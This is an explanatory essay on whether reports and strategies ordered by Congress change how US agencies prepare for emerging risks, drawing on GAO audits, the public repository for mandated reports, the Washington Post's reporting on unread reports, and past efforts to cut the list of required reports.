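# Do Reports and Strategies Ordered by Congress Change How US Agencies Handle Emerging Risks?

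## What a mandated report or strategy is, and what would count as an effect

The United States Congress relies on federal agencies for much of what it knows about how they carry out its laws. A mandated report is a document that a law or a congressional committee orders an agency to send to Congress, once or at intervals. A mandated strategy is a plan that a law orders the executive branch to write, setting goals and dividing the work among agencies. One example is the National Biodefense Strategy of 2018, which Congress ordered in a defense law. Presidents give agencies similar orders. One of the earliest executive orders, according to Richards (2021) in *Executive Orders*, was George Washington's request that his department heads send him "a clear account" of their affairs.

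Most of these documents are routine. *Congressionally Mandated Reports* (2020), a briefing from Congress's nonpartisan research staff at the Congressional Research Service, sorts the requirements into four groups: notices that an agency has acted or is about to act, descriptive reports, plans, and studies. Congress enacted at least 3,359 requirements in 2017 and 2018, many of them notices about moving money. Plans and studies matter most for emerging risks. Congress tends to order a study when nobody yet understands a problem well. For example, in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2019, it set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence and required it to report on advances in the field.

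### Where a mandate comes from

The strongest source of a mandate is a statute, a law that both chambers have passed and the president has signed. A statutory requirement lasts until Congress repeals it or it reaches an expiry date set in the text. Many recurring requirements have no expiry date and continue for years. Requirements in appropriations acts, the yearly spending laws, generally lapse with the fiscal year, though Congress often repeats them in later acts.

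Courts will sometimes enforce a statutory deadline for a report, but they may decline to review its quality. The Global Change Research Act requires the government to produce a climate research plan and a scientific assessment at set intervals. When both were overdue, the Center for Biological Diversity, Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth sued. A federal judge found that the administration had broken the law and set new dates for the two documents, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Federal Judge Orders Administration to Produce Climate Change Reports* (2007). In *Guerrero v. Clinton* (1998), the governments of Guam, the Northern Mariana Islands and Hawaii challenged a federal report on how a compact with Pacific island states affected them. The appeals court declined to review whether the report was adequate, because Congress had asked for it mainly for its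 own use and it had no legal consequences. An agency that submits a thin report on time therefore faces less legal risk than one that submits nothing.

Congress can also add a penalty for lateness. The Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay* describes that option for overdue regulations.

When a committee sends a bill to the full chamber, it usually publishes an explanatory report, which often contains instructions to agencies. These instructions do not bind an agency as the text of the act does, although they affect how agencies read the act (Aherne 2023, *Appropriations Report Language*). For example, Congress gave the FBI $500,000 in 2013 to review how it had carried out the recommendations of the 9/11 Commission, and a statement published alongside the act contained an instruction to report the findings within a year. Private plaintiffs later sued, complaining that the FBI had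 left out evidence. In 2020 a federal court dismissed the claim because the act funded only a review, and the requirement to report appeared only in the accompanying statement. Lawmakers can make a report's instructions binding by writing into the act that they apply. Even when they do not, agencies rarely ignore the committees that will decide next year's budget.

An executive order is a written instruction from the president to the agencies. It has the force of law if it rests on a power that the Constitution or Congress has given the president. It cannot release money that Congress has not appropriated, and a later president can revoke it. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024) describes a 1992 order by George H. W. Bush that required federal contractors to tell employees they did not have to join a union. Each of the next three presidents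 reversed his predecessor's policy. Even an order that survives may not achieve its purpose. Barack Obama ordered the first step toward closing the Guantánamo Bay detention facility in his first week in office, and it was still open fifteen years later.

### The parts of a reporting provision

Most reporting provisions in statute specify what the document must contain, which official must send it, who receives it, when it is due, and whether it is due once or repeatedly. A 2017 law on veterans' education benefits covers all five in a few lines. Congress told the Secretary of Veterans Affairs to improve a computer system, "to the maximum extent possible", so that it could process certain claims electronically with little human work. It also gave the Secretary 180 days from enactment to send Congress a plan for those improvements. The clauses that the Congressional Research Service quotes set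 a deadline for the plan but not for the improvements. Many mandates for strategies do the same, which is one reason a tally of met deadlines can be misleading.

Congress chooses what a report must contain, which official is responsible for it, and who receives it. The required content may be a bare "status update" or a long list of components. A detailed list makes it harder for an agency to skip awkward subjects, but creates more work. Congress most often makes a Cabinet secretary responsible, and it may tell that secretary to write "in consultation" with another, as it did for a defense strategy on the Indo-Asia-Pacific region. A report addressed to Congress as a whole generally goes to one committee in each chamber, so other interested committees may miss it.

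Deadlines are set as calendar dates or as a period after some event, usually the day the law takes effect. A calendar date is easy to check, but it leaves the agency less time to write if the bill passes late. A period after enactment gives the agency the same amount of time whenever the bill passes. If the period starts with a less visible event, such as an agency's decision to waive a rule, congressional staff may not know that a document is due. One-time reports formed the largest group in 2017 and 2018, and recurring reports ranged from monthly to every five years.

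Congress can also require an agency to publish the document or send it for review to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency. A 2018 aviation law allowed 180 days for a strategy on surface transportation security inspectors, then gave GAO another 180 days to assess it.

Some provisions also bar an agency from doing something until it has submitted a required report or strategy. In the defense authorization act for fiscal 2018, Congress barred the Army from spending more than half of that year's money for upgrading its M113 armored vehicles until the Secretary of the Army had submitted a strategy for the upgrade, with a cost analysis. Money held back in this way is often called fenced funds. The M113 provision needed no due date, since any delay kept the Army from spending the rest of the money. Fencing funds may not improve the strategy itself, because the Army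 could get access to the other half by submitting a poor one.

### Six outcomes

"Did the mandate work?" can mean at least six things, and a different kind of evidence bears on each.

1. Delivered: the agency sent the document to the people named in the mandate.
2. Delivered on time: it did so by the stated date.
3. Read: someone who could act on the document, or press others to act, read it.
4. Used in a decision: a legislator or official chose something partly because of it.
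5. Turned into money, staff or rules: the agency gained people, funds, equipment, regulations or working procedures that it would otherwise have lacked.
6. Shown to work in an event: when the outbreak, attack or accident came, those things functioned.

Capacity means staff, money, rules, equipment or procedures that would work when the risk arrives, and it begins at the fifth step. Paper compliance means that an agency meets the wording of a requirement without any change in its capacity or in anyone's decisions. An agency can fully complete the first two steps and still be complying only on paper.

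The steps don't always happen in order. Officials drafting a strategy may discover that two offices each believe the other holds the emergency stockpile, and fix the problem before anyone outside has opened the document. That would be a gain at step five with nothing at step three. A study can also succeed at step four and rightly go no further, if it persuades Congress that a feared problem is small. The evidence is thinner for the later steps. Even delivery is hard to establish, because there is no complete list of what agencies owe Congress or what they have sent. A plan for a rare disaster may not face a real test for decades.

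### What would have happened anyway

Suppose an agency publishes a mandated strategy in June and hires twenty specialists in September. The hiring counts as an effect of the mandate only if, without the order, the agency would not have done it, or would have done it later or less well. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the order, and the way mandates come about makes this counterfactual problem worse than usual.

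Agencies sometimes ask for the orders they receive. Richards describes a "bottom up" route, known from a legal scholar's interviews with former officials, in which an agency drafts an order for the president to sign because it wants the whole executive branch to adopt a policy but has no authority over other agencies. A deadline in such an order may record what the agency already planned to do, so counting met deadlines could overstate the order's effect.

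Congress orders reports on things that already worry it. The same concerns can lead to hearings, press coverage and sometimes money, any of which could change what an agency does. Feinstein, in *Congress in the Administrative State*, finds that oversight hearings have a sizeable effect on agencies' actions, so when a mandate and a hearing come at about the same time, the hearing may have caused the improvement. Comparing programs with and without mandates can also understate a mandate's effect. Legislators worry most about agencies that are doing badly, and a mandate that raises a bad program to a mediocre one will look like a failure beside programs that never needed an order. Reporting requirements can also be a compromise when there aren't enough votes for something stronger. For example, members who disagree about giving the executive a new power may grant it on condition that the agency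 reports on how it uses it.

The Congressional Research Service says that requiring a plan can force an agency to pay attention to matters it might otherwise give lower priority. That is plausible, but it is reasoning about incentives, not a measured result. Better evidence would come from an agency that had shelved the work before the order arrived, or from two similar tasks of which only one had a deadline. A revoked executive order offers another test. If the work continues after the order is revoked, it probably no longer depended on the order, though the order may still have started it.

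### Two expectations

Scholars of Congress have a reason to expect mandates to work at least some of the time. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguishes two ways of overseeing an agency. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress looks for problems itself. Lecture notes on the article from MIT OpenCourseWare (2020) give reading documents, commissioning scientific studies and holding hearings as examples, and describe the method as costly. In "fire alarm" oversight, Congress sets up a system for citizens and interest groups to monitor the agency and complain. Legislators who rely on fire alarms may look idle without having given up control.

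A mandated report can serve either purpose. Committee staff who read it are on patrol. If it is public, outside groups can read it too, and they can notice if it never appears, as the three environmental groups did with the climate assessment. A mandate should therefore change an agency's behavior where someone who cares can see the report and has some way to put pressure on the agency. A long-standing difficulty is that the agency writes the report and knows more than its readers do. Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Learning from Oversight*, write that some scholars assume officials will use their expertise to mislead legislators, while others assume oversight is enough to prevent it. They looked instead for the conditions under which legislators can learn what they need.

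Sociologists of organizations have given grounds for a gloomier view. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) argue that many organizations, including government bureaucracies, produce things that outsiders find hard to judge, so they win support by having the offices, programs and procedures people expect. These often fit badly with the daily work, and close inspection would expose the mismatch. The organization therefore lets the two drift apart, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. Goals become vague, evaluation becomes a ceremony, and staff get the real work done informally. Outsiders go along because accepting the formal picture is easier than inspecting. Meyer and Rowan do not call this fraud, and they leave open whether it does harm on balance. They built their general theory mostly on examples like schools and hospitals and did not test it on reports to Congress.

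Lee Clarke's *Mission Improbable* (1999) applies a similar suspicion to disaster plans. Clarke uses the term "fantasy documents" for plans for a nuclear accident or a huge oil spill that have no chance of succeeding but reassure the public that someone is in control. The phrase came from fieldwork in Alaska after the *Exxon Valdez* spill of 1989, as Clarke recalls in *Lee Clarke on the Disaster Response—or Lack Thereof—in the Gulf*. For a spill of 4,000 barrels, the oil industry projected that skimmers would collect 1,000 barrels, crews would recover 1,500 of the 1,600 that reached the shore, and only 100 would escape both recovery and treatment. The planners had taken assumptions that hold for small spills in fairly closed waters and applied them to big ones. Companies wrote these plans and regulators approved them, so they are not mandated strategies, but the temptation to reassure is the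 same wherever readers cannot check the numbers and the event may never happen. Birkland (2009), in *Disasters, Lessons Learned, and Fantasy Documents*, extends the argument to the "lessons learned" reports that follow a disaster, and argues that many of them exist to prove that somebody in authority has done something.

The two expectations can both hold. Selin (2023), in *Keeping tabs on the executive*, treats oversight as both a symbol and a signal, and a single mandate could be a show for voters and a real warning to an agency. The two views differ over the middle of the ladder. A follower of McCubbins and Schwartz would expect the documents to have readers, and agencies to change more when those readers have more power over them. A follower of Meyer and Rowan would expect presentable documents, goals too vague to fail, and work that goes on as before. A report that arrives on schedule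 fits both views. Frequent lateness fits Meyer and Rowan's view less well, at least on a simple reading, because delivering a document on time is about the easiest way for an agency to look compliant. But lateness makes sense if the people who asked for the report are not looking either, which Meyer and Rowan also expect.

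## Delivery records: are the reports submitted, and on time?

Delivery is the easiest of the six outcomes to define, but nobody can look up the answer because there is no complete list of the reports agencies owe and have sent. The evidence comes from an audit of how the Defense Department handles Congress's orders for reports, a new public repository that one project has tried to match against an official list, and audits of particular late reports.

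### How the Defense Department tracks what it owes

In the defense authorization act for fiscal 2021, Congress told GAO to examine how the Department of Defense responds to reporting requirements. For GAO's *Defense Management* (2022), auditors read the department's rules and reform plans and interviewed officials from 11 of its components, including the Army, the Joint Staff and the comptroller's office. Those 11 accounted for more than 80 percent of the department's requirements in fiscal 2020. The department counted 513 new requirements from Congress in fiscal 2000 and 1,429 in fiscal 2020. Not all of these are for annual reports. Some call for a document only once or only if a certain event occurs, and others ask for briefings. Some appear only in committee reports.

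Staff in the office of the Assistant Secretary of Defense for Legislative Affairs first go through the yearly defense acts and the accompanying committee reports, pick out each demand, decide which component should answer it, and type it into a tracking database that is more than twenty years old. Field said that one person did the reading by hand. The office's officials told GAO that this stage takes three to six months, so a report due 180 days after an act became law could lose half or nearly all of its preparation time before anyone was formally assigned to it. The components therefore read the legislation themselves. Officials from seven of the 11 said that they could do it in days or weeks, because they look only for items likely to come to them. This recovers some time but duplicates the office's reading.

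GAO identified six problems, including slow assignment and wrong assignment. One component put the central office's accuracy above 90 percent, but three others said they regularly dispute their assignments. One contests up to a fifth of them, another up to a quarter, and the third between a quarter and a half. They blamed ambiguous wording in the legislation, among other things. Staff usually settle these disputes by email and the database records only the result, so an official who finds two offices assigned to the same report may not know whether someone made a mistake or wanted both to contribute.

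The other four problems concern records. Components track their work in their own systems, which do not connect to the central database, so staff copy entries into it by hand. Five of the 11 components also keep a spreadsheet. The department had mostly delivered its reports on paper, and committee staff told GAO they had no easy way to find earlier ones. A report that Congress received on time can still look overdue in the central database until the legislative affairs office closes the item. Only that office can do so, and component officials said it insists on the transmittal letter and will not accept a courier's receipt as proof.

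The department has very little data on how well this process works. Legislative affairs officials said that they do not track timeliness consistently and that interest in it varies with the leadership's priorities. Timeliness would be hard to measure anyway, because about two-thirds of the department's active requirements depend on some other event and have no fixed due date. Since 2011 each report's cover has shown its estimated cost, but the estimate leaves out the work of finding, assigning and tracking the requirement and reviewing the draft across the department. After ten months, GAO described the process in detail but gave no figure for the share of reports that arrive on time.

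GAO recommended that the department consult its components about reforms, because officials from 10 of the 11 did not know the extent of the legislative affairs office's plans. It also recommended that the department set measurable goals and have the data to check them. The department agreed with both recommendations, but four years later, in February 2026, GAO still listed them as not carried out. The deputy secretary had issued a memo in December 2024 clarifying who assigns requirements. In September 2025, officials said they had improved the database and were rewriting the department's instruction on the process, but the new instruction had not appeared by February 2026. A change by the Armed Services committees may matter more. They began sending the department spreadsheets of their requirements, which GAO expected to shorten the months of reading considerably.

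### A public repository

Congress took a different approach for the rest of the government. The Access to Congressionally Mandated Reports Act, which it passed in December 2022 as part of another defense authorization act, requires agencies to send copies of their reports to the Government Publishing Office (GPO) between 30 and 60 days after delivering them to Congress. GPO posts the copies on GovInfo, a free public website. Deposits began in October 2023, and GPO had published 128 reports when the collection opened that December. The collection reached 500 reports in October 2024, and about 18 months later GPO announced that it had more than 1,000, from 90 agencies.

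The Act excludes many reports to Congress. The heads of the White House budget office and GPO explained its scope in a joint memo to agencies (Young and Halpern 2023, *Access to Congressionally Mandated Reports Act Implementation Guidance*). The Act covers a report that a statute directs to the House or Senate as a whole, however old the statute is. For reports directed to a committee, according to the memo, the Act applies only if the statute dates from December 23, 2022 or later. Reports that go to the Armed Services, Appropriations, Intelligence or foreign affairs committees are exempt altogether. This exempts most Defense Department reports, because about 74 percent of the department's requirements for fiscal 2020 were associated with the two Armed Services committees. The Act also excludes instructions that appear only in committee reports, because it covers only reports that a statute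 requires.

The Act is somewhat broader than the memo. As printed in GPO's *Public Printing and Documents*, it also covers older committee reports "to the maximum extent practical", unless the committee's chair asks GPO in writing to withhold them. An agency that follows the memo could therefore leave out reports that Congress meant to include, and nobody looking at the repository could tell those omissions from missed deadlines.

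Congress also required GPO to include in the repository a table that users can sort into reports submitted on time, reports submitted late and, "to the extent practicable, reports not submitted" (the text is in PolicyRisk's *Establishment of Online Portal for Congressionally Mandated Reports*). A complete table would provide the on-time rate that the Defense Department could not. But GPO can list a missing report only if it knows the report was due.

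The closest thing to a master list of reports due to Congress is the one the Clerk of the House of Representatives publishes every year under House rules. The Clerk reads the rule as covering only reports that the law directs to the House or Senate, so the list leaves out those that go to committees. That omits many thousands of reports, according to the Congressional Data Coalition's *Interview with Dave Zvenyach*. The Congressional Research Service counted at least 3,359 reporting requirements enacted in 2017 and 2018 alone, while the Clerk's entire list, which covers mandates of every age, has slightly fewer entries.

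Reports sent directly to committees are also hard to trace by other means. The daily *Congressional Record* lists each report that arrives at the House or Senate, but not those that go straight to a committee. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran*, a survey of reporting requirements about that country, found that most of the reports are unclassified but available only to the committees that receive them.

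### Matching the list to the repository

In July 2026 the Congressional Data Coalition, which promotes public access to legislative data, released the first attempt to connect the Clerk's list with the repository. Its *Who is complying with the CMRA?* describes the method and results of Dave Zvenyach, the government technology specialist who did the work. He started with 3,297 mandates on the Clerk's list and 1,057 filings in the repository. The two sets of records have no common identifier.

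The list is a 476-page PDF with most of its text turned sideways, and Zvenyach's program at first skipped six pages that were upright. Those pages held 47 mandates, including all of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's. If he had not noticed, any report deposited by that agency would have looked like one Congress had not ordered.

He first tried to match the records by legal citation, pairing a filing with a mandate when both cited the same statute. That worked for only 22 percent of the filings, mainly because so few of the early deposits carry usable citations. He then had a language model pick the most likely match for each filing from the Clerk's mandates for that agency, and a program checked the choice by comparing agencies, citations and words in the titles. A second pass searched across agencies, because the Clerk sometimes lists a report under the wrong one. For example, a report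 by the Medicare and Medicaid agency is listed under the Social Security Administration. With these changes he matched 659 filings, or 62 percent, to 266 different mandates.

The matches are uneven in quality. When the model was asked to recall which statute required a report, it was right in one of the eight cases Zvenyach checked against the U.S. Code, so he banned that step. Citations taken from the filings were more reliable, and in six of eight the statute explicitly required something to be submitted to a committee. He still planned to verify 426 of the model's matches, starting with the weakest.

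Dividing the 1,057 filings by the 3,297 mandates gives 32 percent, and the coalition uses that comparison in its project summary when it states that GPO has received less than a third of the mandated reports. At least one deposit exists for 266 of the mandates, or 8 percent. The first figure is higher partly because one mandate can produce several filings, as with an annual report, and the matched mandates have about two and a half filings each. The 1,057 also includes 395 filings that match nothing on the Clerk's list and so don't belong in a share of it.

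For example, suppose a list has ten mandates, and over three years agencies deposit three editions of one listed report, two editions of another, and one report that is not on the list. Dividing the six filings by the ten mandates gives 60 percent, but only two of the mandates, or 20 percent, have a deposit in the repository. If five of the other eight were exempt or never fell due in the period, agencies met two of the five obligations that applied to them, or 40 percent. Only this last figure is a compliance rate, and calculating it requires information about each mandate that is in neither the list nor the repository.

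In the real data, the 32 percent figure is not a share of anything, and the 8 percent figure is a share of the wrong total. The Clerk's list includes mandates that the Act exempts and others that may not have fallen due since October 2023, such as reports that depend on an event. It also omits the committee reports that newer statutes require, which the Act does cover. Deposits don't show whether Congress received the reports on time, because they are only copies. An agency could have met its main duty by delivering every report to Congress on time, yet deposited none with GPO. A report that reached Congress two years late would still count toward the 8 percent if the agency deposited it.

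Zvenyach allowed for some of this by calculating the result under a strict reading of the Act's scope, the widest reading, and readings in between. Under every reading, most of the mandates that plausibly required a deposit had nothing in the repository. That conclusion is more certain than any single percentage, though it concerns deposits, not delivery to Congress. He attributed part of the shortfall to uncertainty about the Act's scope and noted that some agencies deposit reports they don't have to.

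After he grouped repeat editions, the 395 unmatched filings came down to 298 possible gaps in the Clerk's list. The evidence is strongest for 68 of these, because the statute the agency cites appears nowhere on the list. They include a run of Coast Guard reports and the Education Department's *Condition of Education*, one of its best-known publications. Another 58 may be matches that he missed, and he has yet to find the legal authority for the remaining 172. Four bodies that file reports, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, have no entries on the list. An agency working only from the Clerk's list could miss a report it owes, and a congressional aide using the same list would not notice.

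### Audits of late reports

GAO has better figures for some individual requirements, where a law sets both the event that triggers a report and the deadline. The most precise come from GAO's *International Commitments* (2026), on the State Department's duty to report agreements with other countries to Congress. Since September 2023 the duty has also covered nonbinding commitments that could significantly affect foreign policy. State must report each one in the month after it is concluded, and again in the month after it takes effect. Between October 2023 and March 2025 State reported 311 of them, and 90 were late at one or both points, by an average of 2.3 monthly cycles. State should have reported one agreement of November 4, 2024 by the end of December, but Congress did not learn of it until the end of March.

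Officials gave ordinary reasons for the delays. Agencies have 15 days to send a new agreement to State's treaty office. They missed that deadline because they were waiting for a signed copy from the foreign government, discussing with State whether a commitment was significant enough to report, or had lost the staff responsible. The treaty office also made administrative errors. State could not readily tell who was at fault, because its database does not record which agency concluded an agreement or when the treaty office received it. Staff had to search their records by hand to find that 19 agencies were responsible for the 90 late items. An online portal that State planned to launch in 2026 will not record this information either.

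GAO cites studies that found similar lateness in periods going back to 1976, four years after Congress first required reporting. In 1978 Congress responded by requiring the president to explain each year why any agreements had been reported late. That requirement expired in 2000 under a law that ended many recurring reports.

The audit's 29 percent late rate applies only to commitments that State reported. The Cato Institute (2026) points out that the law exempts nonbinding commitments made under the authorities of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies. It cites three legal scholars who say that the Defense Department identified more than 6,000 nonbinding agreements in response to their lawsuit. Many of those may be too minor to require reporting anyway. Still, Congress could receive every required notice on time and not know about a large class of commitments.

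In most of these cases a late document deprives Congress of information, but in one it also delayed sanctions. A law on weapons proliferation requires a report every six months naming foreign persons credibly believed to have transferred certain items to or from Iran, North Korea or Syria. The government may impose sanctions under that law only on persons named in a report. GAO's *Nonproliferation* (2015) found that State had delivered six reports since 2006, when the law called for 18. GAO explained in testimony on the audit that State grouped cases by calendar year and sent no report until it had resolved every case in the group, so one difficult case could delay the rest. State sanctioned 23 persons for transfers that came to its attention in 2011, but not until it delivered the report in December 2014.

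State officials said negotiations and relations with other countries can slow the process, and that handling cases by year avoids confusion. State agreed with GAO's recommendation to fix the delays, and GAO later credited State with cutting them from as much as 36 months to between 18 and 20 months. But the report for 2016 did not appear until May 2019, and State said it would keep reporting by calendar year. GAO closed the recommendation as not implemented.

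The Department of Homeland Security's record is more relevant to emerging risks. A 2007 law requires the department to review the nation's homeland security strategy every four years and report the results to Congress. GAO's *Quadrennial Homeland Security Review* (2025) compares the deadlines with the reports the department issued.

| Review for fiscal year | Report due | Report issued |
|---|---|---|
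| 2009 | December 31, 2009 | February 2010 |
| 2013 | December 31, 2013 | June 2014 |
| 2017 | December 31, 2017 | Never |
| 2021 | December 31, 2021 | April 2023 |

The department drafted a report in 2018 and did not issue it. When GAO asked why, the officials then in the policy office couldn't explain, because the people who had worked on it had left and few records remained. Because the report wasn't issued, the department wrote its strategic plan for 2020 to 2024 without an up-to-date review, and the next team had to catch up on nine years of changing threats. GAO recommended that the department write down its procedures so that they wouldn't be lost when staff left. The department expected to finish that by October 2025, but in February 2026 it told GAO that it had paused the work while it reorganized the policy office.

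The same department missed deadlines in two smaller cases. Its appropriations acts for 2018 to 2020 each required a border security plan within 180 days, and GAO found that the department submitted all three plans late, according to HSToday. A defense authorization act also ordered a departmental cybersecurity strategy. Inside Cybersecurity's *DHS missed deadline for submitting comprehensive cybersecurity strategy to Congress* reports that the strategy was still months from completion the week after it was due, when an official told a House subcommittee that it was unfinished.

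These cases can't be averaged into a government-wide rate, because GAO audits what a law requires or a member of Congress requests, and members have more reason to ask about a missing report than about one that arrives regularly. Only the audit of international agreements covers hundreds of items, and it found that more than two-thirds were on time. The causes of lateness are easier to generalize from. Late reports had to pass through several offices, depended on people outside the responsible agency, or relied on staff who left. In the Defense Department and State Department audits, the agency also didn't regularly measure how late its reports were, so a manager trying to improve would have had trouble knowing where to start.

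### What a delivery date leaves out

A delivery log doesn't show whether a report contains what Congress required. In 2018 Congress ordered the Defense Department to submit a plan for standardizing the format of its reports, with a cost estimate and a schedule. The department delivered *A Report on Reports* in May 2019 without either one, but a log would record the requirement as met. Similarly, the law requires State's monthly notices to describe in detail the legal authority behind each nonbinding commitment. State had not been collecting that information from agencies, and it met the requirement with a standard paragraph about the president's constitutional powers, which applied to every commitment on the list unless State indicated otherwise.

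GAO had three analysts separately compare the 2023 homeland security review and its supporting documents with 21 legal requirements. They found that the department had fully met 11, partly met eight and missed two. The law required the review to rank its missions, but it listed six without ranking them, and it had no proper budget plan. Few mandated reports are checked this closely. Issuing the same document on time would have improved the department's delivery record without fixing these omissions.

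An agency may use the analysis for a report even if it never delivers the report. Officials did at least some of the analysis for the 2018 homeland security draft, which never reached Congress, but a delivery log cannot show whether anyone in the department used that analysis. The log also does not record whether a committee opened a report it received.

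## Who reads the reports: interviews, surveys and attempts to cut the list

The evidence about readers is indirect. The best-known example is the Washington Post's *Unrequired Reading* (2014), which follows a yearly report on dog and cat fur from data collection to the congressional committees that received it. Congress banned imports of the fur in 2000 and told the customs agency to report every year on how it enforced the ban. In fiscal 2012 the agency searched 109 commercial shipments and found no illegal fur. Producing the report took at least 15 employees in at least six offices. Staff gathered figures from more than 320 ports of entry, which could take weeks. Someone then spent a couple of days writing a short report, and four offices reviewed it before it went to the deputy commissioner and the commissioner. Seven committees received copies. None told the newspaper that it found the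 reports useful, and a spokesman for one could not confirm that the report had ever arrived.

Michael Mullen, a former customs official, had suggested skipping a year to see whether anyone asked for the report, but his bosses always refused. David Rust, an Agriculture Department employee, in effect ran that test in the 1990s. He sent Congress a careful report on how his agency served the public and got no response. The next year he didn't send one, and still heard nothing. The Forest Service stopped writing a report on timber in southeast Alaska after the employee responsible left, and admitted this only two years later, when a senator's staff asked.

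Congress was then expecting 4,291 reports from 466 agencies and nonprofit groups. A House committee had put the total at 4,637 until the newspaper counted the entries and found more than 300 fewer. The list still included two yearly reports on the Soviet Union. Members had complained about the volume as early as 1928, when they cut 128 of 303 reports, but by 1990 the total had reached 3,448. Jim Manley, a former aide to Senate Democrats, attributed part of the growth to senators letting colleagues order reports on pet subjects to avoid long debates about them.

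The Post relied on interviews and individual cases, and did not survey committee staff or check a sample of reports. Many of the people it quoted had left government and were speaking from memory. It took the fur report from a list of reports the White House already wanted to drop, which were more likely than most to be unread. It also said that some reports, such as those on Medicare's finances and the war in Afghanistan, were well read. The article therefore shows that some mandated reports have no readers in Congress, but not what share. Cliff Stearns, a former Republican congressman, told the newspaper that his staff often threw reports away and that he expected outside groups such as the Heritage Foundation to monitor them, which is roughly what the fire-alarm theory of oversight predicts.

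A blogger at emptywheel replied almost at once in *Unread Reports as the Big Data Dump?* (2014). The blogger went through all 22 reports that Congress expected from the General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings and purchasing, and found a good reason for each. Some exposed waste or fraud, for example, and others checked whether federal buildings were accessible to disabled people. The blogger judged the reports by their titles, so this supports the view that Congress asked for sensible reports but doesn't show whether anyone read them.

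### What Congress let go and what it rescued

Attempts to shorten the list are a better test of demand than interviews, because someone in Congress has to act to keep a report or to end it. The Federal Reports Elimination and Sunset Act of 1995 ended or changed about 200 named requirements. It also provided that periodic reports on the House Clerk's list of January 1993, which would otherwise have continued indefinitely, would end after four years unless a law preserved them. It exempted some reports, including those of inspectors general, the agencies' internal watchdogs. Congress later moved the end date to May 15, 2000.

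Congress then exempted some reports through *An act to exempt certain reports from automatic elimination and sunset* (2000), which became law thirteen days before the deadline. The Congressional Research Service's *Reexamination of Agency Reporting Requirements* counts at least 13 laws between 1999 and 2008 that restored reports. One of them, from 2004, covered the yearly reports on the Social Security and Medicare trust funds, according to US Code notes published by Counsel Stack. At least once, Congress acted too late to prevent a gap in regular reporting.

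Passing a law to save a report takes a lot of effort, so each rescue is good evidence that somebody valued the report, either in Congress or among the groups that lobby it. The evidence is weaker where Congress rescued reports in bulk. For example, it restored every report required by any law "relating to the budget", and a committee explained that it would be impractical to sort through the Clerk's list to identify them. A report that lapsed may have had no readers, or its readers may not have noticed the deadline. The Congressional Research Service concludes that many periodic reports ended, but that it is uncertain how many did, how many of those were still being written in 1995, and how many later came back.

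The sunset applied only to reports on the 1993 list, so it did not affect any later mandate. Congress ordered the fur report in the year the sunset took effect.

The 1995 act also required the president to name more reports that he considered wasteful, and his next budget listed over 400. The Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *Federal Reports Elimination Act of 1998* (1998) describes how Senators John McCain and Carl Levin sent the list to the leaders of the committees responsible for the reports and asked for objections. About 80 percent replied, and their answers cut the list to 187. The final law ended 120 reports and changed 11, nearly a third of the president's list, according to a chapter of the budget for fiscal 2000, *Unnecessary or Wasteful Reports to Congress*.

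A committee's objection to cutting a report does not prove that anyone reads it, because objecting takes very little effort. For more than 25 years, the Social Security Administration has sent Congress a report on its printing operations that includes even the serial number of a forklift. Producing it takes about 95 employees and 87 workdays. The report survived when House committees reviewed a later list of cuts. Only the Joint Committee on Printing receives it, and a spokeswoman for the committee's Republican side told the Washington Post that they had nothing to do with saving it.

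The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of bills for Congress, found that agencies did little or no work on about 90 percent of the reports in the 1998 bill. Some of those requirements duplicated other reports, and agencies did not submit others. The remaining reports cost an average of less than $50,000 a year each, and the office expected savings of about $1 million in the first year. It had estimated that ending or changing more than 200 reports in 1995 would save $2 million a year.

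These sums are small compared with the cost of all the reports, which the last good estimate, from 1993, put at more than $100 million. That is about $29,000 for each of the 3,448 reports that Congress required in 1990. The estimate is old, but the later figures suggest that even a successful effort to cut the list saves little money, because the reports that are easiest to cut are often ones that agencies have already stopped writing.

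Past use is also a poor guide to the value of a report on a rare danger. The reports the Senate committee proposed ending in 1998 included one on the size and condition of a California elk herd, but also one on the National Vaccine Program and one on readiness for a nuclear test ban. A report that warns of an unlikely danger can go unread for years and still be worth having when it is needed. But that argument would justify keeping almost any report, and nobody has shown how often it turns out to be right.

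### The yearly lists

The GPRA Modernization Act of 2010, which updated the Government Performance and Results Act of 1993, required each agency every year to list the reports it produced for Congress. The agency also had to identify those that were outdated or duplicative and ask the committees that received them whether it could stop producing them. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that directs agencies on budgets and management, then published the proposals.

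In the first year, the law required agencies to name at least 10 percent of their reports. According to the Congressional Research Service, OMB appears to have told agencies with too few outdated reports to make up the difference with their least valuable ones. The first list contained 376 proposals, including 269 eliminations and 47 consolidations, according to Free Government Information, a site for government-documents librarians. Some of those reports may have been useful, since agencies had to meet the quota.

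Many agencies named fewer reports to cut than their quota required, even though they have an obvious interest in writing fewer. GAO's *Federal Reports* (2017) found that 18 of the 35 agencies that took part in 2012 fell short. The Department of Health and Human Services named 28 of its 625 reports, under 5 percent. OMB staff said that the quota was hard to enforce on agencies that valued their reports, and that other White House offices also wanted some of them. An environmental council in the president's office took several reports off the list of proposed cuts because it considered them necessary. Those reports had never been addressed to the council, but it was evidently using them or expected to.

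GAO also classified the reasons agencies gave for ending a report, using a sample of 133. About 36 percent of the reasons were that a report was obsolete or not useful, and 30 percent were that it duplicated information available elsewhere. Only about 5 percent cited a lack of congressional interest. That figure doesn't measure how many reports go unread, because agencies may not know whether anyone reads a report, and telling a committee that it ignores one is unlikely to win its agreement to end it.

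Congress adopted few of the proposals. Government Executive (2014) reported that the House voted in 2014 to end 79 reports and that a Senate committee then approved a bill to end or change more than 60. The law that passed that November covered 51 reports, 34 of which came from agencies' proposals. It ended the fur report, according to LegiList's summary. By 2017 OMB had published 523 separate proposals, so Congress had adopted fewer than 7 percent. OMB had run the process every other year although the law required it annually, and it had put the lists on the frequently-asked-questions page of a government website. The congressional staff GAO interviewed did not know the lists were there.

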